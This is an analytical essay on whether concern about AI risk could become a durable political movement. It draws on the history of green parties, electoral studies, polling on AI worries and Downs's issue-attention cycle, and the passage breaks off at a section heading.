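# Could Concern About AI Risk Become a Lasting Political Movement, as Environmentalism Did?

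## What a lasting political movement is, and the two cases compared

Environmentalism entered party politics in 1972. Over the next half century it produced green parties that sat in parliament and occasionally in government in some democracies, large pressure groups and extensive environmental law in others, and very little of either in a few. AI risk concern, the worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, was mostly a specialists' subject until 2022. By the end of 2026 the people who shared it had their own marches, lobbying groups and election funds. It is unclear whether any of these will still exist in ten or twenty years. The history of green politics is a useful guide because the results varied so much, with the same issue doing well in West Germany and badly in neighbouring Denmark during the same decades.

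### The green record since 1972

Bettinga (2001), in *Meet your Greens*, dates green party politics to March 1972, when a public meeting in Hobart town hall formed the first green party, a local one called the United Tasmania Group. New Zealand's Values Party, the first to contest a national election, was founded two months later at a university in Wellington. The West German party of 1980 was the first to use the name "Green".

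Values won 2 per cent of the vote in 1972, 5.2 per cent in 1975 and 2.4 per cent in 1978, according to *Political parties*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. It never won a seat in parliament. New Zealand then used plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes takes the district's only seat, so a party with 5 per cent support in every district wins no seats. After a referendum in 1993, the country switched to proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes, usually once they pass a threshold (5 per cent in Germany). In 1999 the Green Party, which former Values activists had helped to set up, won 5.2 per cent of the vote, the same share as Values in 1975, and got seven members of parliament, according to the textbook chapter *Green parties*.

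In Europe, the Swiss elected the first green to a national parliament in 1979. The West German Greens took 27 seats in 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote, and by the late 1990s greens had joined governments in Belgium, Finland, France, Germany and Italy. The averages below, from the same chapter, show that even the successful parties were small.

| Country | First green MP | 1980s (% of vote) | 1990s | 2000–2006 |
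|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1981 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| Germany (West Germany in the 1980s) | 1983 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Finland | 1983 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Austria | 1986 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Sweden | 1988 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| France | 1997 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| United Kingdom | none by 2006 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Green parties elsewhere had little electoral success. In *When are Green parties successful?*, the political scientist Zack Grant (2018) described those of Norway, Spain and Poland as "fundamentally obscure and inconsequential electoral players". Norway is the surprising case because it is rich, votes by proportional representation and has long had a public that cares about the environment.

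In the United States, by contrast, Congress passed strong environmental laws, many of them in the 1970s, without any push from a green party. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader won 2.7 per cent of the presidential vote on a green ticket in 2000. Six years later, about 232 members of the party held minor offices across 28 states. The party's small size therefore understates the strength of American environmentalism.

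### Four signs of durability

A definition therefore has to cover both the American and German kinds of success. It should also use signs an outsider can check, which rules out the size of a march or a week of headlines. Four signs meet both requirements.

The first is that some voters keep choosing candidates on the issue, election after election. Political scientists call an issue's weight in people's votes its salience, and distinguish it from people's opinions on the issue. Someone may want strict rules on AI and still vote on the price of food. The gap between opinion and salience can be wide and hard to measure. Adam Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that after the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI last among the things that drove votes, at 1 per cent. Yet in an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent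 of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Persistence matters as much as size. The British Greens won 15 per cent in the European election of 1989, but within a few years a recession and a quarrel over local taxes had crowded out the environment as an issue. The German Greens lost every seat they held in the former West Germany in 1990, but came back in 1994 as the country's third party. The German result is much better evidence of a lasting constituency, although the British peak was higher.

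Secondly, a lasting movement has organisations that survive a fall in public attention, with members, staff and income several years after the newspapers lose interest. Values failed this test, because although its candidates kept standing through the 1980s, Te Ara describes the organisation behind them as "largely defunct". Some of its people helped start the new party in 1990, so a movement can outlast its first organisation.

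The third sign is that politicians expect ignoring the issue to hurt them. This is the hardest sign to observe, because outsiders have to infer it from behaviour that would make little sense otherwise, such as a large party rewriting its manifesto to win back voters from a small one.

The last sign is a law or agency that opponents find hard to undo. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required more transparency from developers, and people worried about AI safety counted it as a success, but President Trump rescinded it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a statute, so weakening it takes a new legislative process, though Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the EU was preparing to dilute and delay it.

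None of the four signs measures whether a movement achieves its goals or deserves to. A movement can last for fifty years and lose most of its fights, or it could in principle win a single treaty and disband. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years would presumably prefer the second outcome.

### Parties and pressure groups

A movement can reach these ends in two ways. It can form a party that runs its own candidates, wins seats and bargains with other parties over policy or places in government. Or it can act as a pressure group, which runs no candidates but tries to influence whoever holds office through lobbying, lawsuits, protest and the promise or threat of votes and money.

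Green parties began as niche parties, meaning parties built on a narrow set of issues outside the usual economic conflict between left and right. A niche party benefits from voters knowing exactly what it is for, but its support rises and falls with public concern about its issue. This may be one reason many green parties insist that they have a wider programme.

The two routes can hinder each other. In Britain the big environmental groups lobbied all three main parties and kept their distance from the Greens. *Green parties* explains that the groups had little to gain from supporting a weak party, and that taking sides might have lost them access to government and put off their own members. But without the groups' support the party stayed weak, which gave the groups even less reason to help it.

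The best-known AI groups have so far acted as pressure groups. In the United States they can use a tool that European environmentalists of the 1970s did not have, the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the camps in American AI politics, reports that one super PAC network, Public First, backed Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another in 2026, with money from the AI company Anthropic. Campaigners also use elections in countries with proportional representation. Before Sweden's parliamentary election of 2026, the campaign site RegleraAI.nu warned voters that the election could be the country's last and asked for Sweden to work towards a global pause.

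### How worry about AI became a public campaign

The people who first worried about AI risk tried to change policy by taking jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, rather than by seeking a mass following. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) recounts that many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took shape around Oxford in the 2010s and turned towards threats to humanity's long-term survival. Their "inside game" helped to produce the Biden order and Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited researchers from the leading AI companies to test those companies' models.

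The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI risk to public attention. In 2023 an open letter called for a moratorium on AI development. A year later, Frazier judged that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow the industry. He thought it was still unclear whether the AI safety community was a movement that could mobilise popular support or only a set of people with overlapping worries.

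Street protest started small. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended Pause AI UK's first demonstration, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, attributed the low turnouts to temperament, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". By 2025 some protesters were trying more drastic methods, including a week-long hunger strike outside the same office.

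The jump came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Well-known researchers backed him, including Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people signed up to Pause AI UK within days.

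Fewer of them protested in the street. On 20 October the nonprofit Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August, organised walkouts across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* estimates that around a thousand people marched in London on 21 November to demand a pause. That is still a small crowd for a national campaign at the height of its publicity. Signing up online is free, and nobody can yet know how many of the autumn's recruits will renew a membership or pay a subscription in a quiet year, because there hasn't been one since they joined.

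### Two kinds of opposition to AI

Two weeks after that march, the environmental protest group Extinction Rebellion and a newer campaign, Pull The Plug, organised another, which set off from the same part of London, near the BBC, and also went to Downing Street. It drew hundreds, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The complaints were different from those of the first march. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work to train models and environmental damage from data centres, and calls for democratic oversight of the technology companies. ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit AI far more capable than humans, focuses instead on the danger of human extinction on its front page, *Superintelligent AI*.

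The second London march is part of the AI backlash, the wider opposition to AI that includes anger over data centres, jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies. Concern about AI risk is one part of this backlash, but not the largest. Gage similarly distinguishes an "AI Safety" camp, which believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, from "AI Populists", whose concern is who controls the technology.

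The two can cooperate. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. But the same concession would not satisfy both. A company that moved its data centre, paid for its own electricity and compensated authors would meet several of the backlash's demands, but could still build the systems that ControlAI wants to ban. A strict licence for a handful of leading developers might reassure some people who fear a catastrophe while confirming the populists' complaint about concentrated power. The backlash's success at the polls is therefore weak evidence that AI safety has a constituency of voters, members and donors who would reward or punish politicians over AI risk in particular.

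### Six conditions and the limits of the comparison

Explanations of why green politics lasted in one place and not in another come back to six conditions:

1. Voter demand. Is there a body of people who worry about the issue and go on worrying?
2. Salience. Does the worry decide votes?
3. Electoral rules. Can a small or scattered group of voters win seats, or some other kind of leverage?
4. The response of established parties. They can ignore the issue, oppose it or adopt it.
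5. Coalition strategy. Which other groups join, and what do they want in return?
6. Organisations and laws that carry on when attention falls.

The last condition overlaps with the definition of durability, so the argument could become circular by saying that the movement lasted because it had things that last. The claim is informative only if it means that an organisation or law from one period makes the movement more likely to survive in a later one.

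Comparison works best among green parties, because there are many cases; Grant and his colleague James Tilley could draw on 347 elections. Comparing countries suggests that public concern about the environment is not enough to produce a successful green party. *Green parties* notes that the environment ranked high among public concerns in Denmark and Norway, which had no significant green party, while Belgium had two successful ones and, in a 1999 survey, the lowest environmental awareness in the European Union. New Zealand before and after its change of voting system comes closest to an experiment, since the greens won the same share of the vote in an election under each system, though the two elections were 24 years apart and much else changed in between.

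A long list of conditions also has a weakness, because with six factors and a few dozen countries, a writer can find some combination to fit any result afterwards. The sociologists William Gamson and David Meyer made this complaint about "political opportunity structure", which many scholars of green parties use to combine voting rules, party competition and social change: "Used to explain so much, it may ultimately explain nothing at all."

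Applying these lessons to AI is even harder, because the AI movement is a single case and a young one. The history of environmentalism is useful for identifying obstacles that a new movement is likely to meet and ways earlier activists got past them, but not for estimating its odds of success. The causes also differ, in ways that make the AI campaigners' task easier in some respects and harder in others. Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, argues that his demand is easier to meet than the climate movement's, since nobody has to stop using energy and only a few companies have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. But his supporters think they have very little time. Miller takes heart from the British campaign against the slave trade, which began with a committee in 1787 and won its Act of Parliament in 1807, though Transformer points out that twenty years would be too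 slow for anyone who expects the danger soon.

Any verdict on AI is also provisional, because public campaigning on AI risk is about four years old, much younger than environmentalism. Six years after its founding, the Values Party had no seats in parliament and had just lost more than half its vote.

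## Which voters green parties rely on, and who worries about AI

A movement needs people who care about its issue before electoral rules or party tactics can help it much. Political scientists know a fair amount about who votes green and why some countries have more of these voters than others. Pollsters have also asked many people about AI, but mostly about AI in general or its effect on jobs, and much less often about catastrophe.

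### Post-materialism and the green voter

Support for green parties is usually explained by post-materialism, a thesis that the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed in the 1970s. It holds that people who grow up in economic security give more weight to quality of life than to income and order. People who have lived through hunger or mass unemployment want growth, jobs and redistribution from politics, while those who have never gone short benefit less from extra income and can care more about clean rivers or wildlife. As secure generations replace insecure ones, arguments about how to live should replace arguments about class, and the old parties of the left should lose support because fewer voters want more redistribution.

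The thesis fits research on individual voters. Grant and Tilley (2018), in *Fertile soil*, cite many studies finding that green voters tend to be young and university-educated. They also tend to live in cities and be secular, a profile they share with radical-left voters.

Inglehart originally argued that upbringing shapes people's values, so a country should grow greener over decades as younger generations replace older ones, and a good or bad year should make little difference. He later accepted that a recession pushes every generation back towards material concerns for a while. A movement's supporters should stay loyal through a slump if upbringing matters more, but if current circumstances do, they may leave just when the organisation is also short of money.

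If people take up the environment once their other needs are met, as the thesis holds, critics can object that environmentalism is a concern of the comfortable that other people pay for. A fuel tax costs a village commuter more than a graduate who cycles to an office. *Far right against green* cites research in which rural and suburban people who feared losing income tended to support environmental protection less. This problem limits the support a movement can win and gives its opponents a ready argument against it.

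The history of nuclear power suggests that the objection is incomplete. Many green organisations in Germany, Austria and elsewhere grew directly out of anti-nuclear demonstrations, and the German Greens do better in areas close to nuclear power stations. People can fear an accident at a nearby reactor whatever their education or income, so a visible local dispute can apparently attract people whose support post-materialism alone would not explain.

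### Grant and Tilley's 347 elections

Grant and Tilley tested these ideas on 347 national elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. The countries were the members of the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (without Cyprus, Malta and Liechtenstein), plus Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Most earlier studies had looked only at places where greens regularly stood and won a noticeable share of the vote, which makes it hard to find out why greens fail. Grant and Tilley also included elections where greens did badly and the 129 where no green party stood. The green vote averaged 2.4 per cent across all 347 elections and 3.8 per cent in the 218 where a green party stood.

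When greens ran on a joint list with another party, Grant and Tilley estimated the greens' share of the vote from their share of the list's seats. In Latvia in 2006, for example, a list of greens and farmers won 17 per cent of the vote and 18 seats. The greens got four of those seats, so they count as having won a little under 4 per cent of the vote.

The 129 elections without a green party create a statistical problem. Suppose that two countries have no green party, and that one is poor and nowhere near having one, while the other is richer and just short of supporting one. Both go into the data as 0 per cent. An ordinary regression would take this as evidence that wealth makes no difference, and would underestimate the effect of wealth everywhere else too. The study therefore uses a Tobit model, which assumes that each election has an underlying level of green support, y\*, that can fall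 below zero:

y\* = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Here the x's are the explanatory factors, such as income and unemployment, each b is the effect of one factor, and e is everything the model leaves out. The recorded vote equals y\* when y\* is above zero, and equals zero otherwise. Actual support can't be negative, but negative values of y\* are useful because they represent how far a country is from having a green party.

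Grant and Tilley assume in their model that the same factors decide both whether a party appears and how well it does, which may not be quite right. They quote the political scientist Joseph Willey's observation that would-be founders who see little chance of success tend to form interest groups and pressure existing parties instead. A zero in the data can therefore mean that environmentalists chose another method, as most of them did in the United States.

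Model 1 of the analysis includes three factors that should affect voter demand: income per head, unemployment and the share of electricity from nuclear power. Greens did better in countries with higher incomes or more nuclear power, and worse where unemployment was high. Model 2 adds two institutional factors: the power of regional governments and district magnitude (the number of seats filled in one electoral district).

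The table shows the size of each effect in Model 2. A rise of two standard deviations is roughly the difference between a fairly low value and a fairly high one among these elections.

| Factor | Change in green vote for a two-standard-deviation rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Income per head | +1.7 |
| Unemployment | −2.0 |
| Nuclear share of electricity | +1.4 |
| Regional decentralisation | +1.5 |
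| District magnitude | no significant effect |

These are large effects for parties that average 2.4 per cent of the vote. For a country with no communist past, the model predicts that moving from fairly low to fairly high income in the 2000s raises the green vote from 2.1 to 3.8 per cent. Many parliaments have an entry threshold of 3, 4 or 5 per cent, so a gain of that size can decide whether a party wins seats. The result for district magnitude fits New Zealand's experience, where a new voting system gave the greens seats but no larger share of the vote than in 1975.

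In Model 3, which adds the other parties, each extra percentage point for the radical left goes with about 0.12 points less for the greens, so a radical left party on 10 per cent is associated with a green vote a little over one point lower. This is to be expected, since the two compete for the same young, urban graduates. The strategies of the large established parties made no significant difference in this model, but in a later model in the same study their effect depended on how old the green party was.

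Green parties in ex-communist countries were weaker than national income would predict, by 1.5 to 2.3 points depending on the model. So national wealth leaves a good deal unexplained, even if it is one of the best predictors available.

### How far the results can be trusted

The data are observational, and rich countries also tend to have more universities, more graduates and longer-established democracies, any of which might help green parties. Grant and Tilley also did not measure voters' values. They used income per head as a proxy, and they claim only that their results are consistent with post-materialism.

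The nuclear measure is also rather crude. Austrians voted in 1978 against opening their only nuclear power station, so Austria scores zero on nuclear electricity. Yet its greens, among the strongest in Europe, grew partly out of that dispute.

The finding on unemployment is less certain than it looks in the table. When Grant and Tilley added a separate baseline for each country, so that the model compared a country mainly with its own past, income and nuclear power kept their effects, but the estimate for unemployment became slightly positive and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This suggests that greens are weak in countries that usually have high unemployment. It does not show whether greens lose votes when unemployment rises, which a movement would want to know before a recession.

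The study has two further limits that matter for AI in particular. It covers parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies, so it leaves out the United States, where much of the AI industry and many of the campaigns against it are based. It also explains votes, not seats or laws, so it would miss most of what American environmentalists achieved.

### Environmentalism as a luxury good

Research on how voters assign blame gives more direct evidence of the effect of hard times. In 2017, the political scientists Tarik Abou-Chadi and Mark Kayser applied the economic idea of a luxury good to environmental policy. People spend a larger share of their income on luxury goods as they get richer and cut back sharply when they get poorer. According to Grant and Tilley's summary, the study found that voters who think the economy is weak punish governing parties more severely when they associate those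 parties with environmental policies. In 2010, Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen had found that scepticism about climate change rose with unemployment in American states.

The luxury-goods finding covers only parties in office. Voters can resent a government's carbon tax during a slump and still care about the climate, so they might not punish a green party in opposition. The movement is more likely to be harmed when ministers learn that environmental policy is risky in a slump and drop it.

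In the spring of 2024, World Politics Review's *As Europe Heats Up, Voters Are Cooling on the Greens* described how concern about climate change had fallen as people worried more about the cost of living. Concern returned once the pressure on living costs eased, and in a Europe-wide Euronews poll over half of voters called climate action a priority. Green parties were still expected to lose heavily in the European election a few weeks later, and they did lose seats. The British Greens had a similar experience after their peak in 1989. It seems that an economic downturn can do lasting harm to a green party even if it changes people's opinions for only a year or two.

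### Who worries about AI in the United States

The longest run of evidence on AI comes from two American polling organisations, the Pew Research Center and Gallup. Pew asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results for each year since 2021. Gallup asks workers whether they worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete. In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) put the share who do at 27 per cent, up seven points in a year. Gallup's earlier figures below come from The Hill's *More Americans worry technology could make their jobs obsolete* and, for 2017, from *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report of the same Gallup survey by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

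| Year | More concerned than excited about AI (adults, Pew, %) | More excited than concerned (adults, Pew, %) | Worried that technology will make their job obsolete (workers, Gallup, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | 13 |
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 15 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | – |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 27 |

General concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly moved since, although AI systems have become far more capable. Perhaps nearly everyone inclined to worry was already worried by 2023. Or the question may not capture how strongly people worry, since someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is frightened now gives the same answer both times. Pew's latest survey also dates from June 2026, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the polling centre AP-NORC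 that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of randomly selected respondents. The results varied with the wording of the questions, but every survey found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the reverse. Strong views were also mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey, 17 per cent thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent thought it "extremely good".

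The worried public resembles the green electorate most in age, though the resemblance is recent. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that older adults were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, 55 per cent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited, slightly above the national figure, and that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers.

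Jobs seem to be a large part of the reason. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. In a Gallup survey, 34 per cent of workers under 45 were worried about their own jobs, compared with 19 per cent of older workers. That survey reached only 1,200 adults, not all of whom work, so each age group must have included a few hundred people at most.

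The two groups differ in education. Green voters are disproportionately graduates, but in Pew's survey Poushter and colleagues list people with less education among those most likely to be concerned about AI, along with women and people who use the internet less often. Graduates have, however, become more worried about their own jobs. In 2021 only 8 per cent of American graduates worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete. By 2023 it was 20 per cent, close to the 24 per cent among workers without a degree, whose figure had barely changed. *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (Astro Awani, 2026) reports that the worry rose in both groups in 2026. So graduates have joined a worry that other workers already had, whereas they led in green politics. Gallup found in 2023 that men and women were about equally afraid for their jobs, so the greater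 concern about AI among women in Pew's survey probably has other causes.

The difference between the parties is small. Roser reports that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2026 survey. Only about one in ten in either party was mainly excited. Pew's headline was that Democrats are "now more worried than Republicans", which suggests the gap is new and might grow.

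### Worry about catastrophe

None of these questions is about losing control of AI, but Quinnipiac did ask about that risk in September 2026: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38 per cent said very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser takes the combined 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but people can believe that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely. Many respondents may never have thought about the matter before the poll, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when an interviewer raises human extinction. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people a campaign might recruit, though their answers don't show what they would do.

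The surveys that break down results by age, education and party measured concern about AI in general or about jobs, so the groups they found most concerned may not be the ones most concerned about AI risk. A warehouse worker who expects a robot to replace him and a programmer who expects AI to escape human control both count as "more concerned than excited".

The effective altruists and AI researchers who campaign on AI risk resemble the typical green voter, with a good degree and a secure income. If the polls are right, their potential followers are less educated than they are and divided almost evenly between the two parties. Green parties have mostly grown by winning over people like their own members. AI campaigners could in principle reach a broader public, but they would need to be good at talking to people whose lives are quite different from their own.

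### Concern in rich countries

Post-materialism also predicts more concern in richer countries, and here AI looks more like the environment. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents a Pew survey of 37 countries in which concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income ones. Gallup saw a similar pattern in another survey of 37 countries. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell says that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in these countries also use AI a lot.

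The two surveys came out within a week of each other in September 2026, and their headlines could easily seem contradictory. Gallup found that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*).

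The questions probably explain most of this. Gallup asked about positive and negative emotions. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and in the median country 41 per cent chose it, more than the 37 per cent who were mainly concerned. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise found mixed feelings, with excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide and often present in the same people. Someone who finds AI useful but also fears it can be counted on either side, depending on the question. A movement could persuade these people, but it can't assume they already support it.

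People in richer countries worry more about AI, just as they vote more for green parties. Within countries, though, the patterns differ, because people with less education worry more about AI. If security and education freed people to worry about AI, the best-off citizens of rich countries should be the most concerned, but Pew's 2025 survey found that they were not.

The difference between countries has simpler explanations. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. They may also have more to lose at work, since AI threatens office jobs and rich countries have many of them. TechSpot suggests this is why 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs, while in Nigeria only 26 per cent expect fewer and 27 per cent expect more. In the middle-income countries of the same survey, wealthier and better educated people expected job losses more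 often, though largely because poorer people were more likely to say they were not sure.

South Korea does not fit these patterns well. It is rich, and in 2026, 76 per cent of its people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the joint highest figure in the survey. Yet a year earlier only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in 25 countries. Evidently people can expect AI to destroy jobs and be relaxed about it, perhaps because they expect to gain in other ways or trust their government to cope.

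### Would a downturn raise concern about AI?

The luxury-goods finding rests on the idea that environmental protection costs money that people would rather keep in a bad year. A laid-off steelworker who blames a carbon tax wants less environmental policy, but a laid-off accountant who blames AI presumably wants more regulation of it. If enough people are in the accountant's position, recessions, which have hurt the greens, would strengthen the AI movement.

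This is a conjecture. The surveys show that more American workers fear for their jobs than a year ago, that young people's expectations have worsened fastest, and that majorities in some rich countries expect fewer jobs overall, but they don't track the same people before and after a layoff. The United States has had no deep recession since ChatGPT's release, so no one has been able to observe how one affects concern about AI risk.

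The trend figures show no sign that job fears are raising general concern about AI, and they are mild evidence against the idea. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of workers who feared obsolescence rose by seven points, but general concern about AI rose by only two. If job fears fed strongly into wider worry, general concern should have risen more. The comparison is loose, because Gallup asked workers in August and Pew asked all adults in June.

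In a downturn, people might blame interest rates, imports, immigrants or the government rather than AI, and employers have their own reasons for saying that AI did or didn't cause a layoff. Even workers who do blame AI may ask for severance pay, retraining or a tax on automation. These are demands of the AI backlash, and none would make a catastrophe less likely. A government facing weak growth would also be tempted to seek AI investment, and companies could argue that safety rules destroy jobs, as polluting industries have argued about environmental rules for fifty years.

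Familiarity with AI could also weaken concern about it. Across Gallup's 37 countries, people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt more positive about it. If using AI reassures people, concern should fade as it spreads through offices. But Gault quotes Diego-Rosell's warning that the survey cannot show whether experience makes people comfortable with AI or comfortable people choose to use it. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that Americans who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already, so their positive feelings may come at least partly from the job. If a recession hit office work, they could lose their jobs and those positive feelings too.

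Researchers could test the conjecture without waiting for a national recession by copying Kahn and Kotchen's comparison of American states. They would need to survey the same people repeatedly, asking separately about job fears and loss of control over AI, and compare places with many AI-related layoffs to places with few. If AI is an exception to the luxury-goods pattern, worry about losing control should rise most where the layoffs were worst. If only worry about jobs rises, a recession would add people to the AI backlash but few to an AI safety constituency.

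## How an issue comes to decide votes

Most voters can agree on something for years without any politician gaining or losing by it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reported broad support for safety rules in both states four days before the midterm elections of November 2026. A month earlier, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette had asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. According to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News covered in October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. From these opinions alone, a politician can't tell how many people would vote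 against a candidate who disagreed with them.

### Why a majority may not matter

A candidate deciding what to say about an issue wants to know how many votes would move. Suppose that a share m of voters supports strict rules on AI and that everyone else opposes them. A fraction p of the supporters would switch to a candidate who backed the rules, and a fraction q of the opponents would desert that candidate. The candidate's net gain, as a share of the electorate, is:

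gain = m × p − (1 − m) × q

A candidate might back rules that 70 per cent of voters want and 30 per cent oppose. If only 2 per cent of the supporters would switch their vote to the candidate over the issue, the gain is 1.4 points. If 10 per cent of the opponents would switch away, perhaps because their jobs depend on the industry, the loss is 3 points, and the candidate ends up 1.6 points worse off for siding with the majority. These numbers are invented, but people often explain American gun politics this way. Large majorities favour background checks on all gun sales, but the minority that objects has been more willing to vote, write letters and give money on that issue alone.

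Even an issue that voters care about a great deal may not change an election result. If both candidates promise the same thing, voters can't use the issue to choose between them. Many voters are also so attached to a party that they will forgive one or more disagreements with it. So an issue changes a result only if it matters to enough people, those people see a difference between the candidates, and some of them are willing to change their vote because of it.

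### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972, the American economist Anthony Downs published *Up and Down with Ecology*, an essay on why public attention to a problem rises and falls even when the problem hardly changes. He described a cycle of five stages.

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms experts or interest groups, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions were often worst in this stage. Two of his examples, poverty and racism in the United States, had been worse before most Americans began to worry about them.

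The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A dramatic event makes the public notice the problem, and people feel confident that the country can solve it fairly soon if it tries. Concern about the environment reached this stage in the United States around 1970. An oil spill fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara in January 1969, and about 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day fifteen months later.

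Then people realise that a solution would be expensive. Large groups would also have to give something up, because the problem usually comes from an arrangement that benefits many of them. Car exhaust is an example, since the people who breathe it also want to drive.

This realisation leads to the fourth stage, in which interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some stop thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm and competing for space in the news.

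In the post-problem stage the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention. But the agencies, laws and programmes that politicians created while people were enthusiastic usually carry on, so a campaign that won a law in that period usually keeps it after the public loses interest.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority much more than the majority, that come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and that do not hold people's interest for long on their own. He predicted that interest in the environment would decline too, but more slowly than interest in most other social problems. Pollution was visible and threatened nearly everyone, and the public could blame much of it on a small number of rich companies. "The environment" was also a vague enough cause for many different groups to join.

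This forecast held up quite well. In *Trends in Public Opinion Toward Environmental Issues* (1991), the sociologist Riley Dunlap found that Americans' concern about the environment declined during the 1970s but stayed substantial, then rose to new highs by 1990. The cycle is of limited use for prediction, though, because Downs gave no length for any stage. A campaigner in a quiet year can't tell whether the issue is finished or about to revive.

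AI risk fits some of Downs's description, with a pre-problem stage that lasted until the release of ChatGPT. There has been plenty of alarm since then but not much euphoria, because few people seem to think that governments will solve the problem quickly. By Downs's criteria, AI risk also looks more fragile as a public issue than pollution. The catastrophe that campaigners fear has not happened, so people have no daily reminder of it, and many find AI useful. But a few very rich companies build the most advanced systems, which gives the public someone to blame, as it had with pollution.

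Pew's figures on concern about AI have been almost flat since 2023, but that doesn't show that AI has escaped the cycle Downs described. His cycle is about attention, and people can give a pollster the same worried answer every year while thinking about the subject less and less.

### Issue ownership

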